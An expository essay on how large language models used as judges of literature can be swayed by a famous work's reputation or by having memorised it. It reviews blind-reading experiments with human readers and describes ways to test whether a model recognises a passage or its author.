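# When AI judges of literature already know the famous texts: how reputation enters a blind judgement, and how to test for it

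## How a judge that is not told the author can still know

People now use large language models to score, rank or comment on fiction, poetry and essays. A model in this role is an LLM judge. To keep an author's name from swaying the verdict, a tester can remove it, along with the title and any other sign of where the text came from. This is a blind condition. It fails when the model can identify the author or the work from the remaining words.

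Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* (1987) opens "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." A researcher gives a model these words and the page that follows, without naming the book or its author, and asks for a score out of ten. The model's training data probably included the novel and almost certainly included writing about it. The jurors for the 1988 Pulitzer Prize thought it "destined to become an American classic", in a report quoted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *In Memoriam* (2019). According to the Library of Congress, Morrison's 1993 Nobel citation included the words "visionary force and poetic import". *Beloved* came top in 2006 when *The New York Times* asked several hundred writers, critics and editors for the best American fiction of the previous 25 years, and in 2026 a *Guardian* poll ranked it second among all novels in English. Such praise forms a reputation, meaning the standing of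 a work or author in criticism, prizes, syllabuses and popular opinion. If the model returns a nine, the researcher can't tell from the number alone whether it came from the page, the reputation or both.

### The prompt and the training corpus

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as a function that takes one text, a pair or a list, together with a criterion such as fluency, and returns a score, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation. When the judge chooses between two texts, a researcher can also look at the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B". Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divided the probability of A by the sum of the two, so 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B gives A a score of 0.75. They then swapped the texts and averaged the scores, because position matters a good deal. Awuni,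 Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed pairs of chatbot answers in both orders to judges from four open model families, and 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner after the swap. A test that always shows the famous text first will therefore measure the effect of position as well as fame.

A judge that is not told the author can still know from its training corpus, the text the model learned from, which contains books as well as reviews and criticism of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that several models were trained on Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books. Nothing enters the corpus after the model's cutoff date. For Llama 3.1 that date was in July 2024, and Cooper and colleagues could extract nothing of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel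 published in 2025, except the copyright notice.

Models memorise some of their training texts more fully than others. A model has memorised a text when it has stored that specific text, which shows when it can reproduce the text or assigns it far too high a probability. To test for this, Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of Orwell's *1984*. *Beloved* does not appear to be extractable from beginning to end, even with longer prompts.

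A model can learn a book's reputation without memorizing its text. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) removed a character's name from short passages and had GPT-4 fill it in. GPT-4 got 24.4% right for novels from before 1923 and 23.5% for science fiction and fantasy, but only 2.6% for Pulitzer nominees. Newer models may well have memorized more, but these figures suggest that a model can learn a lot about a prize novel's acclaim while memorizing little of its prose.

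A researcher can measure a work's reputation with a model directly by asking for a title-only score, which the model gives from the author and title alone. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its own field, between asking a model to judge the quality of work and measuring what the model has absorbed about a name. It also notes that models disproportionately recall research that is already highly cited, so work that is already famous in the corpus becomes more so.

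### Three routes from reputation to score

Recognition means that a model identifies a text or its author, whether or not it says so. In the simplest case, it identifies the work, as *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) reports of DeepSeek R1, which was given the opening of *Beloved* and named the book and its author in its reasoning before giving a score. Once a model has identified a book, everything in its training data about that book can affect the score.

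The words "or unstated" in the definition matter because a judge's written reasons are a poor guide to what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers as coming from an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. Verdicts favoured the sources in that order, but the written justifications almost never mentioned the labels. The labels were in the prompt, so this is evidence about cues a judge can see rather than about authors it has worked out. Still, it shows that a judge's failure to mention recognising a text is no proof that it didn't recognise it.

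A model can also infer the author from style, even when the passage was not in its training data. *Neo-Classic* (2026), a benchmark on classical Chinese poetry, helps to separate this from recall of the work. DeepSeek-V3.2 named the poet for 84% of a standard set of Tang dynasty poems and for 96% of those in a famous anthology. For contemporary poems in the classical style, where word-for-word recall is much less likely, it named the poet for 34% to 37%. Human experts reached 65%. Most of the model's success with the Tang poets therefore looks like memory of particular poems, but a third is still a high rate for a test that is supposed to be blind. Models can identify prose writers too. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft. So if a researcher replaces a famous passage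 with an obscure one by the same writer, the model may still recognise the style. Even a wrong inference can affect the judgement, because a model that mistakes an imitator for Morrison may rate the imitator more highly on the strength of Morrison's reputation.

The remaining route needs no name at all. The text is merely familiar, in the sense that the model finds it easy to predict, and the ease itself raises the score. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, where the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to token *i* after seeing the ones before it,

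perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ ).

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model typically gives the next token a probability of one half, and 4 if it typically gives one quarter. Wataoka and colleagues compared models' verdicts on chatbot dialogues with human verdicts. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written the answer.

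Awuni and colleagues found something close to this across model families. Judges favoured answers from their own family by 6.7 percentage points on average. Those answers were also easier for the judges to predict, with typical token probabilities of about 0.50, against 0.25 for answers from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the coefficient for shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not treat this as proof of a cause, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. In that study, a judge's preferences between English and Chinese answers correlated only weakly with differences in perplexity, at about −0.3 to −0.4, and a preference for English remained when perplexity was equal.

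In all of these experiments, the judges rated answers to prompts, not published literature. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) found the highest perplexities in canonical novels and the work of Nobel laureates, and lower than average perplexity in bestsellers. A judge that favours predictable text should therefore mark down a classic it has never seen. Memorisation would remove that penalty for classics the model has seen often, and could turn it into an advantage. This is an inference from the two sets of results; none of these studies measured it.

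### Taste and contamination

Every judge needs prior reading. A model that has learned from thousands of novels and reviews that a concrete first sentence tends to work better than a vague one has acquired a taste, which it can apply to a stranger's manuscript as well as to Morrison. Contamination is narrower. It occurs when knowledge about the particular work or author that is not on the page being judged influences the judgement. A workable test is whether the same consideration would apply to an unknown text with the same features. For example, admiration for the description of a house as spiteful would carry over to the unknown text, but admiration for a Pulitzer winner would not.

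Knowledge of a book's plot can contaminate a blind judgement, just as its prestige can. The opening lines of *Beloved* do not explain which baby's venom fills the house. A model that learned the plot in training can use the fact that the mother killed the child to keep her from slavery, and so find a depth in "a baby's venom" that a first-time reader cannot yet find. Its score then reflects more than the page, even if the novel's prizes had no influence on it.

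The influence of a book's reputation is hard to separate from a judgement of its text when criticism has taught the reader to see what was on the page all along. The critic Ann Snitow reviewed *Beloved* in 1987 and found its ghost "hollow" and the novel "airless", then changed her view after reading other critics' interpretations. Human critics ordinarily learn this way, but when a judge compares *Beloved* with an unpublished manuscript, what it has learned from criticism gives *Beloved* an advantage, because nobody has written the criticism that might help the manuscript in the same way.

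If a model learned its idea of good prose largely from the canon, it may undervalue writers who work differently. A test for recognition will not find this fault, because it affects recognised and unrecognised texts alike.

### The recognition effect

The recognition effect is the score a text gets when the judge recognises it, minus the score the same text would get if the judge did not.

recognition effect = *S*(text, recognised) − *S*(text, not recognised)

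*S* is best treated as an average over repeated runs with the same prompt, since a model's scores vary from run to run. The recognition effect can be negative, because a judge that recognises a widely mocked bestseller may mark it down. The definition depends on identification, so it covers a model that knows the work or infers its author. It leaves out familiarity without identification, which can raise both scores equally and cancel in the subtraction, so a judge with a recognition effect of zero may still be contaminated.

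We can observe only one of the two scores for a given model and passage. If the model recognises the opening of *Beloved*, we get *S*(text, recognised), but not the score it would have given without recognising the text. Statisticians call such a pair potential outcomes, and the same problem arises in medicine, where a patient either took the drug or did not. Running the prompt again does not help, because the model still recognises the text. Telling the model to ignore the author does not remove what it knows. Nor is it safe to treat the runs in which it does not name Morrison as unrecognised, because a judge's commentary reveals little about whether it recognised the text.

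Tests of recognition therefore use substitutes for the missing score, each with a limitation. A label experiment presents the same text under different stated authors or origins. This measures how a name in the prompt affects the judgement, but it cannot undo recognition that comes from the text itself. A pastiche, a new passage written in imitation of an author's style, has no critical history, but it is a different text and may be a worse one. Researchers can also train a model on an invented critical reputation for a text nobody knows, which keeps the text the same but changes the judge.

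### Fame and quality

The tempting shortcut is to compare famous passages with unknown ones and call the difference bias. The trouble is that famous works may be famous because they are good. The observed gap is the sum of two parts:

gap = recognition effect + [*S*(famous, not recognised) − *S*(unknown, not recognised)]

The part in brackets is the difference the judge would find between the texts if it recognised neither. With invented scores out of ten:

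| Source of the gap | Famous passage, recognised | Famous passage, not recognised | Unknown passage, not recognised | Observed gap | Recognition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Reputation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher sees the 9 in the second column and the 7 in the fourth, but nobody observes the third column. Only that column distinguishes a judge with no recognition effect from one whose whole gap comes from reputation. An 8 there would mean that half the gap comes from reputation and half from the text. A 6 would mean that the judge would prefer the unknown passage if it judged the text alone.

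Awuni and colleagues found the same problem when measuring whether judges favour their own model family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured which family wrote the stronger answers, with a correlation of 0.95. By this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 0.160, and Yi unbiased, at −0.004. When they held the candidate family fixed and compared judges instead, both scored 0.076. The equivalent test for literature is to hold the passage fixed and vary whether the judge recognises it.

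Using more texts will not fix the shortcut. Comparing a thousand famous passages with a thousand unknown ones would measure the gap very precisely, but it would remain just as unclear how much of the gap comes from reputation and how much from quality. Chehbouni and colleagues use measurement theory to distinguish random error, which makes a measure unreliable but can be reduced by averaging, from systematic error, which makes a measure invalid however often it is repeated. They also observe that early work validated LLM judges mainly by their correlation with human scores. That check can mislead for famous literature, because if the human scorers knew that Morrison wrote the passage, a contaminated judge may agree with them more closely.

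## What blind reading by people shows about text and reputation

Human scores are a better check on an LLM judge when the scorers don't know whose passage they are reading. Most people have read only a small part of published literature and remember little of it word for word, so they usually won't recognise a page without names. Their average score can serve as a rough substitute for the score a model would give a famous page if it didn't recognise it, which nobody can observe. If a model scores a page of a prize novel far above a page by an unpublished writer, but blind readers score the two equally, there is reason to suspect that reputation affected the model's scores.

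A difference between a model's scores and those of blind human readers does not prove that reputation influenced the model, because models and people also differ in taste. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strictly blind comparison in which people found stories by humans and by AI largely indistinguishable in quality. An LLM judge's scores differed significantly from theirs on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and on several it gave every AI story full marks, even though those stories had no reputation to inflate their scores.

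### Richards's unsigned poems

At Cambridge in the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards ran the best-known experiment in blind reading. *Practical Criticism* (Richards, 1929) describes how he handed out sheets of four poems without the poets' names and collected written comments a week later. About 60% of his audience returned comments, and most of those who did were undergraduates reading English. They rarely recognised a poem, partly because Richards had modernised Donne's spelling and disguised a reference to the war in a poem by the army chaplain G. A. Studdert Kennedy.

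Here are his rough percentages for seven of the thirteen poems:

| Poet | Poem | Favourable | Unfavourable | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew | *The Temple* | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| G. A. Studdert Kennedy | from *More Rough Rhymes of a Padre* | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Christina Rossetti | *Spring Quiet* | 51 | 43 | 6 |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins | *Spring and Fall* | 31 | 59 | 10 |
| John Donne | "At the round earth's imagined corners" | 30 | 42 | 28 |
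| D. H. Lawrence | *Piano* | 19 | 66 | 15 |
| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow | *In the Churchyard at Cambridge* | 5 | 92 | 3 |

Studdert Kennedy told Richards that no criticism of his poems could be harsher than his own, yet his poem did much better than Donne's. Richards warned against relying on the percentages, since people liked and disliked the poems for such different reasons. But he concluded that the rank of famous poets rests largely on authority. When we know we are reading Milton or Shelley, he wrote, much of our approval goes "not to the poetry but to an idol".

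Richards's blind readers disagreed with the canon, but he had no second group who saw the names, so his results don't show how the same people would have judged the poems with the names attached. Later experimenters made that comparison. In *A rose by any other name* (2012), Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues found that a famous name raises a poem's rating.

Richards also thought his students had often misread the poems. Many could not work out the plain sense, and others reacted to a stock theme instead of the poem in front of them. He left out a large number of noncommittal comments from readers who felt lost without an author or a period to guide them. A famous name can create unearned admiration, but it can also persuade a reader to keep going with a difficult poem until it makes sense. So if a model rates the Donne sonnet higher than Richards's students did, it may be responding to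 Donne's fame, or it may have understood the poem better.

### The Dutch survey

A much larger set of ratings comes from a 2013 Dutch national survey about 401 recent novels, which 13,784 people completed. Van Dalen-Oskam (2023), in *The Riddle of Literary Quality*, explains that participants saw a list of authors and titles, without covers, and ticked the books they had read. They then rated up to seven at a time for general quality and literary quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending*, which had won the Man Booker Prize, tied for the highest literary quality score, 6.6. *Fifty Shades of Grey* had the lowest, 2.1.

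These people rated whole novels from memory and were shown the author's name, so their scores reflect both text and reputation. The organisers also asked them to rate books they had not read but had an opinion about, which gives a human counterpart to a title-only score. For *Fifty Shades of Grey*, 4,310 people had an opinion without having read it. Non-readers gave the novels with the highest literary ratings about the same scores as readers did, but they usually rated the novels at the bottom more harshly.

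Van Dalen-Oskam infers that the reputation of a book or its author played a part in the ratings. That must be right for the non-readers, who had little else to judge by, but the inference is weaker for the readers. People who haven't read a book often get their opinion from people who have, so the two groups could agree even if every reader had judged only the text.

### Eight novels without their names

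In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) had readers rate eight of the Dutch novels blind. Four had scored at least 5.5 for literary quality in the survey, and the other four between 3.5 and 5. The 48 readers, recruited from the researchers' own social network, rated a 250-word fragment of each novel on the survey's seven-point literary scale. Each fragment came from the start of a chapter other than the first, with the main characters' names cut to initials.

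| Novel | Genre | Mean blind rating | Blind rank | Survey rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortier, *Godenslaap* | literary | 5.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Durlacher, *De held* | literary | 4.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Dijkzeul, *Gouden bergen* | suspense | 4.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Den Tex, *Wachtwoord* | suspense | 4.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Smit, *Vloed* | literary | 4.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Van der Heijden, *Tonio* | literary | 4.3 | 6 | 2 |
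| Dorrestein, *De stiefmoeder* | literary | 4.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Appel, *Van twee kanten* | suspense | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If *d* is the difference between a novel's two ranks and *n* is the number of novels,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences between the last two columns add up to 46, which gives a correlation of about 0.45. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen calculated the correlation separately for each reader and found that most were above 0.4. They took this as a sign that people can detect literariness in the text. That is plausible, but with only eight novels a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. They called the analysis exploratory and did not test its significance.

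*Tonio* is the most striking case. It scored 6.3 in the survey but only 4.3 in the blind test, and it was third on the list of books that people had opinions about without having read them. Reputation may explain some of the two-point difference, but so may the way the book was rated. The survey participants rated the whole book, while the blind readers rated a single page, which may not have been a good one. The blind readers also gave few high marks. Only the fragment from *Godenslaap*, which came first in both rankings, averaged above 5, and its score still dropped from 6.6 in the survey to 5.8.

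The two suspense novels that rose in the blind ranking pose the same difficulty. Their genre may have lowered their standing in the survey. Or they may have good sentences but weaker plots, and nobody can judge a plot from 250 words. A reviewer had called the plot of *Gouden bergen* predictable.

Even without the names, readers still applied some ideas about prestige. Several marked down the fragment of *Wachtwoord* because it mentioned football. Readers also reacted differently to the same details. A line in the Dorrestein fragment in which a woman thinks of herself as "Mrs Pacman" contributed to a 6 from one reader and a 1 from another.

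### Why the machine predictions were closer to the survey

Van Cranenburgh and Koolen also compared the blind ratings with predictions from two statistical models, both much simpler than an LLM judge. Researchers had trained the models to predict the survey's average ratings from features of the novels' texts, and tested them on novels held out of the training. One model used word pairs and pieces of sentence structure from 1,000 sentences of each novel, and explained 61.1% of the variation in literary ratings. The other used topics and numerical summaries of 1,000-word fragments, and explained 52.2%.

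Those figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.78 and 0.72, but they aren't directly comparable with the 0.45. The models predicted ratings across all 401 novels, including romances that are easy to tell from literary fiction. The blind readers saw only eight novels, and the researchers had excluded those with the lowest ratings. Still, for each of the eight novels except those by Durlacher and Dijkzeul, the predictions were closer to the survey ratings than the blind readers' ratings were.

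One possible explanation is that the models pick up real signs of literary quality that untrained readers miss. The models also had an unfair advantage, because they had learned how survey participants used the scale and had at least four times as much text.

I think the more important explanation for anyone testing an LLM judge is that the survey was not a neutral measure of quality.

The survey's participants had rated literary novels by women about half a point lower than those by men, and suspense novels lower than literary ones. If genre and the author's gender can be detected in the prose, a model can learn to predict the prejudice along with the quality. Its predictions will then be closer to the survey ratings than blind readers' verdicts are. The blind readers may differ more from the survey partly because the names influenced them less.

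None of this requires the model to recognise a book. A bias against suspense fiction would lower an unknown thriller's score as much as a famous one's, so it is taste rather than contamination. But anyone who validates an LLM judge against ratings like the survey's will reward the bias. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), Claude 3 Opus matched the assigned categories of 90 poems (good, medium or bad) better than non-expert human judges did. It is similarly unclear whether the model read the poems better or had absorbed more of whatever led someone to assign those categories.

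### The Literary Pepsi Challenge

A year before the blind test, van Cranenburgh and Koolen, in *The Literary Pepsi Challenge*, had proposed a more ambitious design. Readers with an interest or expertise in literature would see two anonymous fragments of equal length and choose the more literary one. A computer program would select the fragments, so that the researchers couldn't pick flattering ones. The choices would then produce a ranking through the Elo system, which chess uses. In its standard form, the probability that fragment A beats fragment B depends on their ratings *R*:

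P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means A should win about 64% of the time. Readers don't need to agree on what a 5 out of 7 means, which removes one of the problems with the later test.

The researchers also proposed a second experiment, in which they would alter the fragments by changing the protagonist's gender, the sentence construction or the topic. If readers preferred a fragment less often after its hero became a heroine, with everything else the same, the change of gender would be the likely cause. The same method would work on an LLM judge. The 2020 test, however, used unaltered fragments and asked readers to rate them instead of comparing pairs.

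Two large prediction errors were part of the motivation. The statistical model predicted 5.4 for *The Sense of an Ending*, which actually scored 6.6, and 4.7 for Elizabeth Gilbert's *Eat, Pray, Love*, which scored 3.5. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen suspected that the Booker Prize had raised Barnes's rating and that bias had lowered Gilbert's. But an imperfect model tends to predict extreme scores as closer to the average than they are, so errors like these would appear even if reputation had no effect. The prediction for Gilbert, 4.7, is almost exactly the average of all the survey's literary ratings. The evidence for bias is slightly better in her case, because when the researchers showed five anonymous fragments to a handful of visitors at a meeting, hers was the only one that everybody took for a highly rated novel.

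### Dickens or Bulwer-Lytton?

People often cite a quiz by Mikhail Simkin as proof that literary fame is arbitrary. The quiz, reported in *Scientific evaluation of Charles Dickens* (Simkin 2009; published in a journal in 2013), asked people online whether each of twelve short passages was by Dickens or by Edward Bulwer-Lytton, a Victorian novelist who now has an annual bad-writing contest named after him. The 9,461 participants averaged 5.78 correct answers, or 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The 602 who took the quiz from English-speaking universities did no better, at 48.0%. Simkin concluded that the two men's prose was of the same quality.

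That doesn't follow, because identifying the author of an extract is not the same as judging it. A reader could much prefer one passage and still attribute it to the wrong author. Simkin's data suggest that some participants did notice a difference. If everyone had guessed, about two people would have got all twelve answers right and about two would have got them all wrong. The numbers were 37 and 38. As Simkin explains, some people could evidently sort the passages by style without knowing which style was Dickens's.

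The result is also less firm than the large number of participants makes it look. It measures precisely how people answered these twelve questions, but twelve passages are a small sample of two long careers. About 74% of participants attributed one passage from Bulwer-Lytton's *Paul Clifford* to Dickens, while only 41% correctly attributed one from *Great Expectations* to him. Without those two passages, the average score rises to 51%. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen add that the extracts were only three or four sentences long and that Simkin had not selected people with an interest in literature.

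Simkin argued in *Statistics against irritations*, a reply to critics in *Significance*, that fame can grow because people copy one another. In 2011, American parents named 20,153 babies Jacob and only 237 Samson, though nobody thinks Jacob is 85 times better as a name. Large differences in fame therefore don't require large differences in quality, but the example doesn't establish whether copying explains Dickens's fame.

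Other identification tasks have the same limitation. Bar-Hillel and colleagues wrote imitations of poems by celebrated Israeli poets, spending no more than 10 to 15 minutes on each. When they showed 245 students a real poem beside its imitation, the students picked the real one 54% of the time. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labelled as human 54% of the poems by established poets and 52% of those by a language model. These results show that readers struggle to identify where a poem came from, but not which poems they would have rated higher.

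A language model could get every answer right on Simkin's quiz by remembering the novels, so a perfect score would not be evidence that it judges prose well.

### *Casablanca* under another title

In the early 1980s, the journalist Chuck Ross typed up the script of *Casablanca* and sent it to 217 agencies as the work of an unknown writer. He changed only the title, to that of the unproduced play behind the film, *Everybody Comes to Rick's*, and the name of the pianist, from Sam to Dooley. *The Most Outrageous Experiment Ever Conducted in the Movie Industry* (Ross, 2012) reprints the results, which first appeared in *Film Comment* in 1982.

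Ninety agencies refused to read an unsolicited script, seven never replied and eighteen copies apparently got lost in the post. Of the 85 agencies that said they had read it, 33 recognised it, 41 rejected it outright, and eight rejected it but noticed a resemblance to *Casablanca*. Three offered to take the writer on, and one suggested turning the script into a novel. The figures are slightly unreliable, because these responses add up to 86 instead of 85 and the full count covers only 200 of the 217 agencies. Still, roughly nine in ten of the agencies that did not recognise the script rejected it.

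The rejections are weak evidence that the script's fame exceeds its merit. Ross did not send the same agencies an unknown script for comparison, and agents reject most of what strangers send them. Many of their reasons had little to do with quality. One agent thought that filming on location would make the script hard to sell, and another saw no market for stories about the Second World War. A third called the writing excellent but still turned it down.

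Of the agencies that read the script, 39% recognised it despite its new title and one changed name, so removing names does not guarantee a blind test. Eight agencies saw a resemblance to *Casablanca*, and one of them advised Ross to move the story further away from it. Partial recognition can therefore count against a text, and an LLM judge that half-recognises a famous passage might likewise mark it down as an imitation.

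### Using blind readers as a yardstick

To compare a model with blind readers, a researcher can give both the same famous and unknown passages, with the same question and the same scale. If *M* is the model's average score and *H* is the blind readers' average,

excess = [*M*(famous) − *M*(unknown)] − [*H*(famous) − *H*(unknown)].

Suppose the model gives the famous passages 9 and the unknown ones 7, while people give them 6.5 and 6. The model's gap is 2 points and the human gap is 0.5, so the excess is 1.5. Comparing gaps rather than raw marks cancels any general tendency of the model to mark higher than people do, but not a difference in taste. If the model gives ornate prose more credit than the readers do and the famous passages are more ornate, there will be an excess even without recognition. The researcher can check for this by including unknown passages that are just as ornate.

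Van Cranenburgh and Koolen compare rating a 250-word fragment to judging a wine from a single drop. Longer extracts would give people a fairer chance to judge but would also make the book easier to recognise.

Once each passage has about 50 ratings, a researcher with a fixed budget will usually learn more by adding passages, including several from each book, than by adding readers. The 48 blind ratings of *Tonio* had a standard deviation of 1.3, so their average has a standard error of about 0.19, which is fairly precise for one fragment. But that average is weak evidence of how readers would have rated another page of *Tonio*, and eight fragments are too few to conclude much about famous novels in general.

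Human readers can also recognise texts, so researchers have to ask them whether they do. In their main rating experiment, Bar-Hillel and colleagues excluded 17 people who recognised a real poem, and two more who "recognised" a poem that the researchers had made up. They did not test professional experts, because experts would probably have known the poems. The people best qualified to judge a famous text have often already read it, and excluding them leaves readers who are less likely to know the text but also less experienced. For well-known works, a researcher may have to accept less expert readers, or find experts in the literature of another language or period who have not read these particular texts.

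## Checking whether the model recognises the text or its author

A model is usually less reliable than a person at saying whether it has read a passage before, because it may decline to guess, guess wrongly or leave out a name it could have given. A tester therefore needs several checks, preferably starting with the one that takes the least work. The tester can ask the model for the author and title, test how much of the wording it remembers, search its training data if the developer has published it, and then see whether the model can identify the author from style alone. Each check should use the exact model and passages that will be used in the judging.

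### Asking for the author and title

The tester opens a new session, pastes in the passage and asks who wrote it and what it comes from. The session has to be separate because a name mentioned before the score becomes part of the prompt, so the judgement is no longer blind. Web search and any stored information about the user should be turned off. One reader of The Argument who tried to reproduce Kelsey Piper's experience with Claude at first kept getting other writers' names, most of which were on a list in the reader's saved preferences.

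The best way to check whether a judge knows who wrote a passage is to ask it outright, because it can write a whole paragraph about the passage without mentioning an author it could name. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations of 5 to 30 words. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations when asked who wrote them, but for only 13.0% when asked to summarise the context in which the author wrote them. Even when the prompt included the author's name, DeepSeek-V3.1 left it out of 17% to 18% of its summaries.

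A direct question can also overstate the problem, because a model that can name Morrison when asked may not use her identity when it is only asked for a score. The question about context is closer to ordinary judging, so it is worth asking both questions, in separate sessions. Where the reasoning is visible, a researcher can also count how often the model names the book while judging.

A model may refuse to name an author it could identify, so a tester should ask for a best guess with a probability attached and record any refusal as missing data. Piper, for example, had to write a longer prompt before Claude would guess the author of a college application essay, because Claude initially avoided identifying a student. Repeating the test also helps, but if the model fails to name the author in 20 independent runs, its true rate of success could still be as high as 14%, because a model with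 that rate has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A model may name the right author by guessing. If it names Toni Morrison for every lyrical passage about slavery, it will be right about *Beloved* without recognising it. To check for this, a tester can mix in passages by unknown writers on similar subjects and count how often the model gives the same name. If it names Morrison for 90% of her pages and 5% of the others, it is recognising something. If it names her for 60% of the others, it is mostly guessing from the subject. The wrong guesses are worth keeping because they can affect the scores too.

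### Filling in a missing name

A model may remember a passage but fail to connect it with a title. The name cloze checks memory of the wording more directly. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a character's name in 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained no other names. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel and 57% on *1984*.

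When GPT-4 made a mistake, it was about four times as likely to offer a name typical of the books it had memorised best as one typical of the books it had memorised least. Its knowledge of well-known books therefore affected its answers about other books.

Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, repeated the test with open models and found that many of the passages could be identified from clues. Some contained words such as "Muggles", or names such as "Hogwarts" that the automatic filter had missed. In others, a character's way of speaking was enough to identify the passage. The main character was the right answer for 29.48% of the English passages, so a model that recognised every book and always guessed its main character would have scored far above GPT-4's average of 6.81% without remembering any of the text. ChatGPT may have guessed in this way with Tolkien's *The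 Silmarillion*. It never answered "Melkor", which was correct eight times, but it wrongly answered "Aragorn" four times.

Zhang and colleagues were partly interested in copyright, where it matters a great deal whether a model has stored the sentences or only recognised the book. This flaw is less serious for someone testing a literary judge, because a model that sees "Muggles" and answers "Harry" has recognised the book, which is what the tester wanted to know.

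Low scores on the name cloze are harder to interpret, because a model that can't supply the name may still identify the novel from a longer passage. The test also can't use passages without names, which rules out much first-person and lyrical prose. I would use one of its successors instead.

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple test of memorisation on four books. They gave ChatGPT ten tokens from a passage, asked it to continue, and counted how many of the next ten tokens matched the book. To measure how often matches occur by chance, they also ran the test on a machine translation of a novelist's unpublished Chinese draft. The draft scored 0.005, while the least memorised of the four published novels scored 0.038. Four books are too few to validate the method, but it works with models that return only words, and any tester can likewise include a text that the model cannot have seen.

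### How probable is the next line?

When a developer releases a model's weights, a researcher can see the probability of every token and does not have to wait for the model to produce the text. Cooper and colleagues used these probabilities in their test of whether a model given 50 tokens from a book would continue with exactly the next 50. If *p*₁ is the probability of the first token in the continuation, *p*₂ the probability of the second given everything before it, and so on, the probability of the whole continuation is

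*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

The probability of a 50-token continuation is the product of its token probabilities, so even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical token probability of about 87%.

| Typical probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of attempts to get the exact text | Memorised by the 0.1% rule? |
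|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 10⁻¹⁵ | a thousand million million | no |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 | no |
| 87% | 0.1% | 1,000 | just |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 | yes |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 | yes |
| 98% | 36% | 3 | yes |

They then repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which gives roughly 27,000 windows of 100 tokens each for *The Great Gatsby*. The windows overlap heavily because nobody knows how the developer divided the book during training. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised continuation. Someone testing a judge needs to run this only on the test passages, and a 250-word page has about a hundred windows.

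The 0.1% threshold is strict, even though it looks low. In the 2025 novel that Llama 3.1 could not have seen, no continuation had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Even a continuation at 10⁻¹⁵, where a typical token has a probability of about one half, would be a trillion times less likely than one that just meets the threshold.

The full study covered 200 books and 14 models. Half of the books were a random sample from the pirated collection Books3, and the researchers chose the other half, which included popular titles and books by authors suing Meta. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, had coverage below 2% for most of the books. It had memorised only about 0.6% of random extracts from Books3.

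Such averages don't predict a model's coverage of a particular famous book. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of about 96% for the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book when prompted with a few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta, no model reached 0.4%, although several had been trained on it.

Coverage also varies between models. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had 3.9% and 5.8%. A tester whose judge is a closed model therefore can't safely assume that results from an open model carry over to it. The most quotable lines are an exception. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, both containing quotations that appear widely online. It is sensible to avoid such lines when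 choosing passages, or at least to test them separately.

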